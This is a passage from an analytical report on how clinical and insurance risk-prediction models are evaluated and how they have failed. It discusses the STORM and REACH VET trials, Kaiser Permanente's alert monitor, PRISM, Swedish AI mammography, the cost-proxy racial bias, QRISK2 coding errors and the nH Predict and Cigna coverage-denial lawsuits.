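Even if the Polish result is real, it does not show automation bias in the usual sense, because the software was off and gave no advice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the result "skill reallocation", meaning that people practise a task less once a tool does it reliably. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń,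 Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses and ask for better trials.

### Agreement and deference look the same

Hospital records seldom include the clinician's own first answer, which both reliance ratios require. The Swedish computer correctly diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 899 patients. For those patients, a doctor who read the tracing carefully and one who copied the printout would have entered the same diagnosis in the chart. A wrong diagnosis in the chart could also have come from either doctor.

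A hospital could partly test how alerts affect care by running a model silently for some months, recording what clinicians do, and then switching the alerts on. If more patients then received unnecessary antibiotics, the alerts would be a likely cause. The hospital would still have to rule out other changes, such as the new patients and heavier workload seen in Poland.

Experiments can isolate the effect of wrong advice, but their results do not always match what happens in practice. In a simulation that Lindow and colleagues cite, two tracings came with a wrong computer diagnosis. Only 24% of primary care doctors corrected the first and 10% the second. In real care, doctors corrected 53% of the computer's mistakes in Sweden, 76% in Bogun's study and 85% in another hospital study. Two tracings are a small sample and may have been unusually difficult. Doctors with a real patient can also repeat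 the test or ask a cardiologist. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates how often wrong diagnoses go uncorrected in practice, but even in real care the Swedish doctors left 47% of the mistakes uncorrected.

Participants in experiments often accept wrong advice, while doctors on the wards dismiss most medication alerts. Accuracy explains some of this difference. The suggestions in Dratsch's mammography experiment were right 70% of the time and the Swedish computer's heart diagnoses 91%, while Michigan's sepsis alerts were right 12% of the time. Effort may explain more, because accepting a suggested diagnosis saves a doctor work, while acting on an alert usually adds to it. A high override rate is therefore not proof that a hospital's doctors will also question a diagnosis the software has already filled in.

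Hospital data are least informative about omission errors, which were very common among the students in Lyell's study, because override logs don't record alerts that never appeared. At Michigan, about 1,710 hospital stays with sepsis produced no alert, and the model's accuracy figures cannot show how many of those patients waited longer for treatment because someone was reassured by the lack of an alert.

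## Trials of programmes that assign people to review model output

A model's accuracy figures also cannot show whether patients do better when someone has to act on its output. To find out, researchers have to compare patients whose scores someone must review with similar patients whose scores no one has to. They have studied five large programmes this way.

| Programme | Who gets a score | Cutoff | Who reviews | What the reviewers do |
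|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM, US veterans | Patients with an opioid prescription | Top 1% nationally, later top 5% | A team from several disciplines | Reconsider the treatment and record the review |
| REACH VET, US veterans | Everyone who has had care in the past two years | Top 0.1% at each facility | A coordinator, then a clinician | Re-evaluate care and contact the patient |
| Advance Alert Monitor, Kaiser Permanente | Adults on hospital wards | 8% risk of deterioration within 12 hours | A remote nurse, then the hospital's rapid response team | Check the record, then assess the patient |
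| PRISM, Wales | Patients of 32 general practices | None compulsory | The patient's GP | Nothing fixed |
| Swedish mammography trial | Women attending breast screening | 10 on a scale of 1 to 10 | Two radiologists at 10, one below it | Read the scan and decide whether to recall the woman |

If patients in such a programme do better, it may be because the score picked the right people, or because extra attention from staff might help almost anyone. The difficulty of telling these apart can be shown with invented numbers for emergency hospital admissions in a year among 1,000 elderly patients under four arrangements.

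| | Ordinary staff | Extra nurses |
|---|---|---|
| No model (doctors choose whom the nurses visit) | 100 | 90 |
| Model scores every patient | 98 | 80 |

A trial that compares ordinary care with the full programme finds 20 fewer admissions, but it cannot show that the nurses would have prevented 10 of them without a model, or that the scores alone would have prevented only two. Researchers have to compare the two arrangements in the bottom row, where everyone has a score, to measure what the nurses add, and the two in the right-hand column, where the nurses are the same, to measure what the score adds.

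### STORM

The Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) uses a model to estimate the chance that a Veterans Health Administration patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019) describes a dashboard that updates every night and sorts patients into four categories, from low to very high risk. The dashboard also displays their risk factors, upcoming appointments and the protective measures already in place. According to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, the US Defense Health System also uses STORM, and researchers have validated few of the many tools proposed for estimating overdose risk.

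In March 2018 the Veterans Health Administration ordered its medical centres to review the case of every patient in the very high-risk category. Reviewers consider the patient's risk and prescriptions and decide whether to add protection, such as a referral to a pain specialist or a supply of naloxone, which reverses an overdose. They record the review in the patient's notes. The order called for a team with expertise in pain, addiction and mental health, but centres organised the work differently. At the Orlando centre, clinical pharmacists set up and lead the reviews, according to Hundley, Nguyen and colleagues (2024).

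The agency used the order to run two experiments at once across 140 medical centres. One varied the cutoff for review, and the other varied what would happen to centres that left reviews undone.

At first, "very high risk" meant the top 1% of scores nationally, a predicted risk above 16.56%. The agency later widened the category to the top 5%, a predicted risk above 6.09%. In a stepped-wedge trial, it randomly assigned every centre to make this change in either February or August 2019. In the spring of 2019, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% therefore had to have a review at centres that had made the change but not at the others, although clinicians at both could see her score. The trial measured the effect of adding the label and the required review to a score that clinicians already had.

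The trial included 44,042 patients who ranked between the top 1% and the top 5%, and the researchers followed each of them for up to 127 days. It excluded patients in the top 1% because they needed a review throughout, so it provides no evidence about whether reviews help the patients with the highest scores.

| | Review not required | Review required | After statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
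| Patients | 32,197 | 11,845 | |
| Had a case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | Odds 5.1 times as high |
| Had a serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% | No significant difference |
| Died | 6.7% | 6.9% | Odds 22% lower (95% confidence interval 6% to 35%) |

The serious adverse events included overdoses, falls, other accidents and suicide-related events. The lack of any difference could hide a real reduction, because a clinician who reviews a patient's care may record a fall or an overdose that would otherwise have stayed out of the notes. Deaths are recorded whether or not anyone reviews the patient, so they are the more reliable measure.

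The result for deaths has its own weaknesses. In the raw figures, slightly more patients died when review was required. The benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the month, the medical centre and the patients' characteristics. A stepped-wedge trial needs such an adjustment because the wider mandate always comes later and death rates may be changing anyway, but the adjustment makes the finding depend heavily on the statistical model. The researchers also added deaths as an outcome after the trial had begun, and they treat the result as exploratory.

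The size of the benefit is also hard to explain by the reviews alone. Odds 22% lower would bring a death rate of 6.7% down to about 5.3%, or 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The mandate led to about 256 more reviews per 1,000 patients. If the people reviewed were otherwise as likely to die as the rest, about 17 of the 256 would have died without a review. To produce the whole benefit, the reviews would have had to prevent 14 of those 17 deaths, or about four in five, which few treatments do. At the cautious end of the confidence interval, where the odds fall by 6%, the reviews would have had to prevent only about one death in five, which is easier to believe.

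The mandate may have helped in other ways. A doctor who sees "very high risk" beside a patient's name may take more care even without a formal review. Patients under the mandate received an average of 0.5 more of the ten possible protective measures. Some centres may also have begun reviewing more patients before they had to, which would make the mandate look less effective than it was. A modest reduction in deaths is credible, but 22% is probably too high an estimate.

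The expansion required many centres to do far more reviews without a matching increase in staff, which strained clinicians' time. The health system had formally assigned every flagged patient to a reviewer, but seven in ten patients who should have had a review had no record of one, and most of the newly flagged patients were not reviewed.

### Pressure to complete the reviews

The second experiment tested whether a warning would lead centres to complete more reviews. Half the centres, chosen at random, received the order with a warning that they would have to write an action plan and accept outside coaching and extra oversight if they had reviewed fewer than 97% of their very high-risk patients after six months. The others received the same order and target without the warning.

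Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, found no difference in deaths or serious adverse events related to opioids between patients at centres with the warning and patients at centres without it. Patients at the centres without the warning were significantly more likely to have a case review.

*Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout* (Rogal, Chinman and colleagues, 2020) looked at 89 of the centres between July and September 2018, when the category still covered only the top 1%. The typical centre had 18 patients to review and completed 71% of the reviews. Of the centres without the warning, 30% reached the 97% target, compared with 11% of those with it.

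Rogal and colleagues suggest several reasons. Staff may have seen the prospect of oversight as a threat and lost enthusiasm. The two notices may have been too similar to have different effects, or the centres may have needed more time. Some regional managers also imposed their own oversight on every centre in their area, which would have made the two groups more alike. These last three reasons could explain why the warning did not help, but not why centres without it did better. The remaining explanations are staff resentment and chance, and chance is a real possibility with only 89 centres.

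The experiment tested pressure to complete reviews, not accountability for reviewers' decisions. A centre could complete 97% of its reviews by hurrying them. The experiment's results therefore do not contradict Skitka's finding that students checked automation more carefully when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions.

Rogal and colleagues also asked each centre which of 68 methods it had used to complete the reviews. Four were associated with higher completion rates, including monitoring progress and adjusting the process, and meeting regularly to share lessons. These practices are sensible, but with 68 comparisons one would expect three or four to look significant by chance. Centres where pharmacists had previously given doctors more one-to-one training on pain treatment also completed more reviews, perhaps because those centres already took the subject more seriously.

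### Higher mortality among patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder

A later analysis of the cutoff experiment, summarised in Rastegar's *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, found harm among veterans newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder (opioid addiction) during the trial. It compared 8,930 patients whose medical centre was already under the wider mandate with 19,321 whose centre was not. Of these 28,251 patients, 1.4% (roughly 400) died within 90 days. After adjustment, the odds of death were 1.74 times as high under the wider mandate (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.87). Serious adverse events did not differ significantly between the groups.

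If the adjusted ratio also held for the raw death rates, about 11 in 1,000 patients died without the wider mandate and 19 or 20 in 1,000 died with it. So the same policy appears to have reduced deaths in the main trial but increased them here.

Both findings can be true because they concern different patients. The main trial included patients with opioid prescriptions whose scores fell between the top 1% and the top 5%. The later analysis included patients with a new diagnosis regardless of their score, and some of them had no opioid prescription that STORM could have flagged. A policy can help most of the patients it covers while harming a minority, but this does not explain why patients with opioid use disorder would come to harm.

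Rastegar, a physician, suggests that doctors may have stopped or reduced opioids too quickly. Someone dependent on a prescribed opioid who suddenly loses it may turn to street drugs of unknown strength. Among patients who had an opioid prescription in the 90 days before the diagnosis and none in the 90 days after, the odds of death were 5.87 times as high under the wider mandate.

That figure is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems, because the group with no later prescription includes patients who died before they could collect one. Suppose two hospitals each diagnose 1,000 patients who take prescribed opioids. At each hospital, ten die before their next prescription and nobody else dies. Doctors stop opioids for 490 of the other patients at the first hospital and 90 at the second. Among patients with no later prescription, 10 of 500 died at the first hospital (2%) and 10 of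 100 at the second (10%). The second hospital's death rate in this group is five times as high, although the same number of patients died at each hospital, because its doctors stopped opioids for fewer people.

The mandate could have changed which patients lost their prescriptions. If it did, the patients being compared would differ for reasons other than the harm of losing their prescriptions. The researchers also chose this comparison after seeing their main result, and the confidence interval for the comparison runs from 1.85 to 18.58. Rapid withdrawal remains a plausible cause, but testing it properly would require data on when and how quickly each patient's dose fell.

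Rastegar also points to a shortage of support for people with a new diagnosis, which fits the strain centres reported when required reviews increased. Clinicians working through the longer list may have had less time for patients starting addiction treatment, including those STORM never flagged. If so, the harm should be greatest at the centres with the fewest staff per required review, and the agency's records could show whether it was.

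The mandate may also have changed who received the diagnosis. Patients in the main trial were much sicker than the average patient newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. Their death rate was 6.7% in 127 days, equivalent to nearly 5% in 90 days, compared with 1.4% for the average newly diagnosed patient. If reviewers noticed signs of addiction in more of these very ill patients, the death rate among the newly diagnosed would rise even if no additional veteran died. But to account for the entire increase, the extra patients would have to make up more than a fifth of everyone diagnosed under the wider mandate. Because that share is large and the statistical adjustment should have removed some of the effect, a change in diagnosis probably explains only part of the increase.

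The apparent harm could also be due to chance, since the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Like the benefit in the main trial, it is too large to attribute easily to the reviews themselves. The researchers grouped patients by the medical centre that diagnosed them, not by whether anyone reviewed their case. If the wider mandate led to reviews for a quarter of these patients, every 1,000 reviews would have to cause about 34 deaths in a group where only 11 people would otherwise have died. The estimates of harm and benefit are probably both exaggerated, or both include effects of the mandate on patients who had no review.

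The evidence of harm is too weak to justify abandoning case reviews but strong enough to justify monitoring for harm. A health system that reviews opioid prescriptions could track each patient's dose after the review. It could also count deaths separately among patients with opioid use disorder, because an average across all patients listed for review would hide those deaths.

### REACH VET

REACH VET, the suicide-prevention programme, has a much shorter list than STORM, and its staff now complete nearly all the required steps. A clinician has two weeks to re-evaluate a flagged patient's care and get in touch, but the programme does not prescribe a particular treatment. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by McCarthy, one of the programme's researchers, reports the share of flagged patients whose care clinicians had evaluated and the share they had tried to contact by September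 2021, which was 99% for each. Clinicians reached 89% of those they tried to contact, up from 71% in December 2018.

The Veterans Health Administration introduced REACH VET everywhere within a few months without randomising it, so McCarthy and colleagues had to construct a comparison. Simply comparing patients before and after they joined the list would have been misleading, because the model flags people at their worst moments, such as just after a suicide attempt, and many would improve anyway.

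The researchers also calculated scores for 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find the patients it would have flagged. In both periods, they also followed patients whose scores fell just short of the list, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%. For each group, they compared the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt in the six months before the score with the share in the six months after.

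| | Top 0.1% | Next tier, 0.1% to 0.3% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the programme | Down 10 points | Down 4 points | 6 points |
| Before the programme | Down 7 points | Down 3 points | 4 points |

The share fell by 10 percentage points among flagged patients in REACH VET and by 7 points among similar patients whose scores nobody had seen. Subtracting the changes in the comparison groups left a fall of 2 points attributable to the programme. This triple-differences design compares flagged patients who had staff assigned to them with equally high-scoring patients who did not, so it measures the effect of acting on the score.

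Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate from 2 points to 5, the figure the study emphasises. This change is surprisingly large, given that the groups differed little in age or sex. The method also assumes that the groups would have followed similar trends without the programme, but small differences in trend remained for most outcomes. The programme probably reduced recorded attempts, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

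Other results were consistent with patients getting more help. Those without a recent safety plan (a written list of steps to take in a suicidal crisis) became about 8 percentage points more likely to get one. Patients also kept slightly more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits.

The study found no effect on deaths within six months. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the comparison to more patients and up to 24 months, and again found none. They estimated that the suicide rate within a year was 25% higher with the programme, but the confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 67% higher. At two years, the estimated rate was 8% lower (interval from 32% lower to 24% higher).

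These intervals are consistent with both a useful benefit and some harm. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicides over a year, but they had about 247,000. Attempts are much easier to study because they are far more common. Harris and colleagues counted about 325 attempts and deaths combined per month among flagged patients, compared with three or four deaths per month. Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may work less well for some of those most likely to die, such as men and people who use more lethal methods.

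VA officials present the programme more favourably. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) quotes the department's chief AI officer, who told Congress that REACH VET had identified over 130,000 veterans at elevated risk, "improving outpatient care and reducing suicide attempts". The evaluation supports both claimed benefits, with reservations about the size of the effects, but it does not support a claim that the programme has saved lives.

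### The 2025 revision of REACH VET

In 2024 The Fuller Project, a news organisation, reported that the model favoured men. It gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no comparable group of women, and it left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. One in three women veterans and one in 50 men tell a VA clinician that they have experienced military sexual trauma.

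By June 2025, the agency was using a new model, REACH VET 2.0. It accounts for both kinds of violence, as Government Executive (2025) reported, and no longer uses race or ethnicity. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, the model's developers used the records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and about 650 predictors, compared with 61 in the old model. The laboratory reports that the new model finds more at-risk patients and performs equitably across demographic groups.

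The programme still flags the top 0.1%, so the revision changes who is on the list but not its length. If it flags more women, it will flag fewer men. Coordinators still pass names to clinicians, who decide what to do. Dent and colleagues used deaths only up to 2021, and both their results and the earlier ones concern patients chosen by the old model. A more accurate list should give staff more chances to prevent a suicide, but accuracy figures do not measure whether they prevent more.

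### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

In both veterans' programmes, clinicians fit reviews around their other work. At Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, dedicated nurses do the first review. Its Advance Alert Monitor estimates every hour how likely each ward patient is to die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. When the risk reaches 8%, an alert goes to a nurse who works away from the hospital, so ward staff do not have to deal with the raw alerts. The nurse reads the patient's record and, if the alert seems sound, calls the hospital's rapid response team, which assesses the patient.

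Escobar, Liu and colleagues reported the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020. Kaiser Permanente introduced the programme at 19 hospitals, one after another, between 2016 and 2019. Patients reached the alert threshold in 43,949 hospital stays. The programme was running during 15,487 of these stays. It had not yet started during the other 28,462, so the software calculated the score but nobody received an alert. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower where the programme was running (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

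Because both groups had scores above the threshold, the difference reflects what people did about the alerts. But the hospitals did not join in random order, and care may have improved over those years for other reasons. The study also can't show how much the remote nurses' screening contributed, because no hospital sent the alerts straight to the ward. The nurses may help mainly by removing false alarms before hospital staff start to ignore alerts.

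### Risk scores for Welsh GPs

A trial reported by Snooks and colleagues in BMJ Quality & Safety in 2019 randomised the order in which 32 general practices in Wales received PRISM, software that estimated each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year. The practices also got training and support from two GPs who knew the software, but no extra staff to act on the scores. The trial did not require doctors to review everyone above a set score.

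The programme was meant to help GPs keep people out of hospital, but across about 230,000 patients, emergency admissions rose by 1%. Emergency department attendances rose by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and time in hospital by 3%. Health service costs rose by £76 per patient, and the researchers found no sign that patients benefited.

GPs who looked more closely at high-risk patients may have found problems that needed hospital treatment. Some of the extra care could have been worthwhile, though a rise in emergency admissions is poor evidence of better prevention. The Welsh health service was also paying practices at the time to focus on their highest-risk patients. GPs without the software therefore had a reason to look for the same patients, so the trial compared PRISM with more active care than usual.

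The Wales and Kaiser Permanente studies differ in too many ways besides staffing to show that scores are useless without dedicated staff. One difference is in the treatment available, and even an accurate score can be useless if no effective treatment follows it, however many people review it. A patient who is deteriorating on a ward needs treatment within hours, and the rapid response team knows how to give it, but a GP who learns that someone is likely to need a hospital bed within a year may have nothing new to offer.

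### One radiologist or two

In the Swedish mammography trial, the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each scan. Two radiologists normally read every scan in Swedish screening. In the AI group, the software rated each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans rated 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the more suspicious scans.

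In interim results, radiologists in the AI group found more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings. But if the AI gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer, one radiologist reads it instead of two, and the score may falsely reassure that radiologist. The researchers could check for this by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that these were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to make a substantial increase in missed cancers unlikely.

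This is the only one of the five programmes in which a person examined every case, including those the model rated low-risk. That was possible because a radiologist can read a mammogram quickly and Sweden was already paying two radiologists to read each one. A health system that produces a million scores a month cannot have a person examine every case.

Because the trial randomised individual women, its overall result is more reliable than those of the other trials. But the AI group differed from the comparison group in both the number of readers and the information they had. The AI marks on the scans may have led readers to the extra cancers, while the savings came from the change in staffing. A third group, with AI marks and two radiologists for every scan, would have shown how many more cancers a second reader finds when AI marks are available.

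### Isolating what the model adds

STORM's cutoff experiment, the REACH VET evaluation and the Kaiser Permanente study all compared patients who had similar scores but differed in whether staff had to act on those scores. None compared the model with another way of choosing patients for the same staff. The results could have been just as good if the reviewers had worked from a list of recently hospitalised patients or of patients whom doctors had nominated.

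A health system could compare the model with a simpler rule by randomly assigning each centre a list from one or the other for its reviewers to use, with both lists the same length. The trial would have to measure outcomes for all the patients at each centre, since the two lists would contain different people. A more ambitious trial would randomise both the list and the staff, as in the four arrangements in the invented example. It would need many centres, because the difference between two reasonable lists is likely to be smaller than that between review and no review.

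Where a trial is impossible, researchers can use regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above a cutoff with those just below it. In STORM, patients with predicted risks of 6.0% and 6.2% are nearly identical, but after the expansion only those at 6.2% required a review. Any sudden difference in their outcomes would be due to the review or the label. The method works only for patients near the cutoff, and like the existing studies, it measures the effect of the staff and not of the model.

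The switch to REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025 offers a rare chance to study the model itself. If the coordinators' and clinicians' tasks stayed the same while the names on the list changed, a difference in outcomes across all patients would be evidence about the scores. However, the agency changed every centre's model at about the same time, so researchers would have to separate the effect of the new list from everything else that changed that year. The comparison would have been much stronger if the agency had introduced the new model at randomly chosen centres first, as it did with STORM's cutoff.

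## Cases in which population-scale models failed patients

Few models that score whole populations have had evaluations like those at the Veterans Health Administration. Most of what outsiders know about these models' failures comes from regulators, journalists, lawsuits and researchers who obtained the records. These accounts can explain how a particular failure happened and who dealt with it, but they are a poor guide to how often models fail.

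### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, tested a widely used example. It scored patients by how much it predicted their care would cost. Cost is convenient to predict because it appears in billing records and sick people tend to cost more.

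Two women may have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease but different medical bills. One sees her doctors regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and goes only when she has to, so her care costs $8,000. A model that ranks patients by predicted cost will place the second woman lower even if it predicts both bills exactly, although she is just as ill and may need the help more.

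Black patients in the United States have worse access to care, so less money is spent on treating them than on White patients. Black patients in the study were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They made up 17.7% of the people selected for extra help, and the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, that change would move 288 places from White patients to sicker Black patients.

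The health system in the study automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores and asked primary care doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile. The doctors' choices removed only a small part of the disparity. A doctor can notice that one patient is sicker than her score suggests, but finding the racial pattern requires comparing the health of many patients with the same score.

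An ordinary accuracy audit would not have revealed the fault either, because the model predicted costs well. Finding it required asking whether cost was the right thing to predict. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians may each have lacked the knowledge to see the problem. That judgement benefits from hindsight, but it helps explain how a model could pass through several groups without anyone catching the fault.

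The software scored about 70 million patients a year in the United States, according to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study. This figure does not show how many patients were harmed, because the researchers measured the disparity at one academic medical centre. They later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. The affected patients received no invitation, rather than a refusal, so they were in no position to complain.

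### A heart-risk calculator with the wrong inputs

QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs in England used it to help decide which patients to offer treatment such as statins, which lower cholesterol. In 2016 the company TPP discovered a fault in the version built into SystmOne, its software for general practices.

The QRISK2 formula itself was sound. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2016), attributed the wrong scores to "code mapping errors". GP software stores diagnoses and test results as codes, which SystmOne had to translate into inputs for the calculator. It translated some of them wrongly, so the formula calculated risk from incorrect patient data.

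According to a letter to practices published by Pulse, the errors arose when SystmOne filled in the QRISK2 calculator from a patient's record, or when a practice used the scores to search its records for patients at risk. GPs who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got a correct score, as did those who used QRISK2 online. Scores going back to 2009 could be wrong.

Early reports put the number of affected patients at about 50,000, or roughly 20 at each of 2,500 practices, according to Practice Index's *Software glitch raises statin doubts*. TPP later confirmed that the number was 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*. Some scores were too high and others too low. The MHRA considered the overall risk to patients low.

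GPs were expected to question the scores they saw. TPP called the calculator "an advisory tool" in a statement quoted in Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016). For example, a GP who offers statins at a risk of 10% or more would see nothing wrong with a score of 9% for a patient whose true risk is 11%. She could find the error by retyping the patient's details, but the software fills in the form to save her that work. A hundred affected patients in seven years also averages only about one a month for a whole practice.

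Comparing scores across patients would have been much more effective. An analyst could have run a few thousand records through both SystmOne and the online calculator and looked for scores that differed. Unlike an audit of a suicide or sepsis model, this would not have required waiting for patient outcomes, because the two calculators should have given identical answers.

TPP identified the errors in April 2016. In May practices found the calculator disabled at the MHRA's direction. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that the MHRA would also investigate whether the calculator should have stayed active for so long. By 9 June the MHRA could confirm that TPP had fixed the fault.

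The company corrected the software, but doctors had already used it to make decisions. GPs at thousands of practices that had not caused the fault had to contact patients with wrong scores, identify those who might benefit from reassessment and discuss treatment with them. The MHRA's account does not give the number of patients who had gone without a statin they needed or taken one unnecessarily.

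### Frances Walter's 17th day

NaviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million other patients. By 2015 naviHealth was managing care for plans with more than two million members.

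Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman who lived alone and had a shattered shoulder. In 2019 the nH Predict algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. According to her medical notes, she was in extreme pain and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

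A physician involved in the decision, a naviHealth medical director, cited the 16.6-day estimate two days before the denial and asserted that Walter had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings. The insurer, Security Health Plan, declined to discuss the case, citing privacy law.

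A careful reading of Walter's chart should have been enough to catch this error, without special knowledge of the algorithm. The case is therefore an example of a named reviewer failing to correct a prediction, not of a prediction going unreviewed. It is unclear from the case whether the medical director deferred to the estimate or reached the same conclusion independently and cited the estimate in support.

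### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020, after Walter had lost her coverage. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care.

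Carol Clemens later joined the suit. Ziegler (2026) recounts that Clemens's insurer refused to keep paying ten days after she entered a nursing facility, when she could not eat solid food or walk without help. She appealed, and the insurer rejected the appeal a day later.

Internal naviHealth documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a single 20-day stay. Former employees told Ross and Herman that staff could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. In 2021, when some staff complained that a physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior naviHealth manager told the reporters that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document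 in a case.

UnitedHealth Group's fullest reply is in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. Uncertain cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians. UnitedHealth says that only these directors can deny coverage, and that they consider each patient individually and do not rely on nH Predict.

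But UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. Even if physicians make every denial, as UnitedHealth says, and never see the prediction, the software could still affect how long patients receive care. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage that day, while an equally ill patient reviewed on day 25 gets at least eight more days.

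The lawsuit is best known for its allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If so, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and there would be no information about the other 99,800 denials. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

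Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% an overestimate, but some of them may be too ill to try. High reversal rates are also not unique to naviHealth. According to the same article, federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed nursing-home denials ended in approval, compared with 97% of those that naviHealth had processed.

A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The increase could be seen only by comparing many patients' cases over time. But UnitedHealth took on naviHealth's staff and policies along with its software, so the increase cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone. It also does not show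 how many of the added denials were wrong.

The court has not decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgement. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court can resolve those claims without deciding whether the software was accurate or whether a particular patient needed more care.

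In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records from before 2019 so that the plaintiffs could establish what had changed, but refused their request for nH Predict's source code (Becker's Hospital Review, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The records may be more useful than the code in this dispute. If stays began to end on the predicted day far more often than before, that would suggest the prediction was influencing decisions, though some of the change could come from scheduling reviews for that day.

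In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they had been promised. On 1 September 2026, the court allowed UnitedHealth to respond with a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected members and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip because the court told the parties to propose new deadlines in its September ruling, recorded in its *Minute Entry* (2026).

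### Cigna's bulk denials

A lawsuit against Cigna, another large insurer, concerns PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that does not forecast patients' recovery. The plaintiffs allege that it automatically rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual review that California law requires. According to the complaint, Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, at about one a second.

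CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* cites a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months. At the alleged speed of one second per claim, 300,000 denials would take 83 hours, whereas at five minutes per claim they would take 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 80 doctors for those two months. If the alleged speed is right, a doctor's signature on a denial is not evidence that the doctor reviewed the claim.

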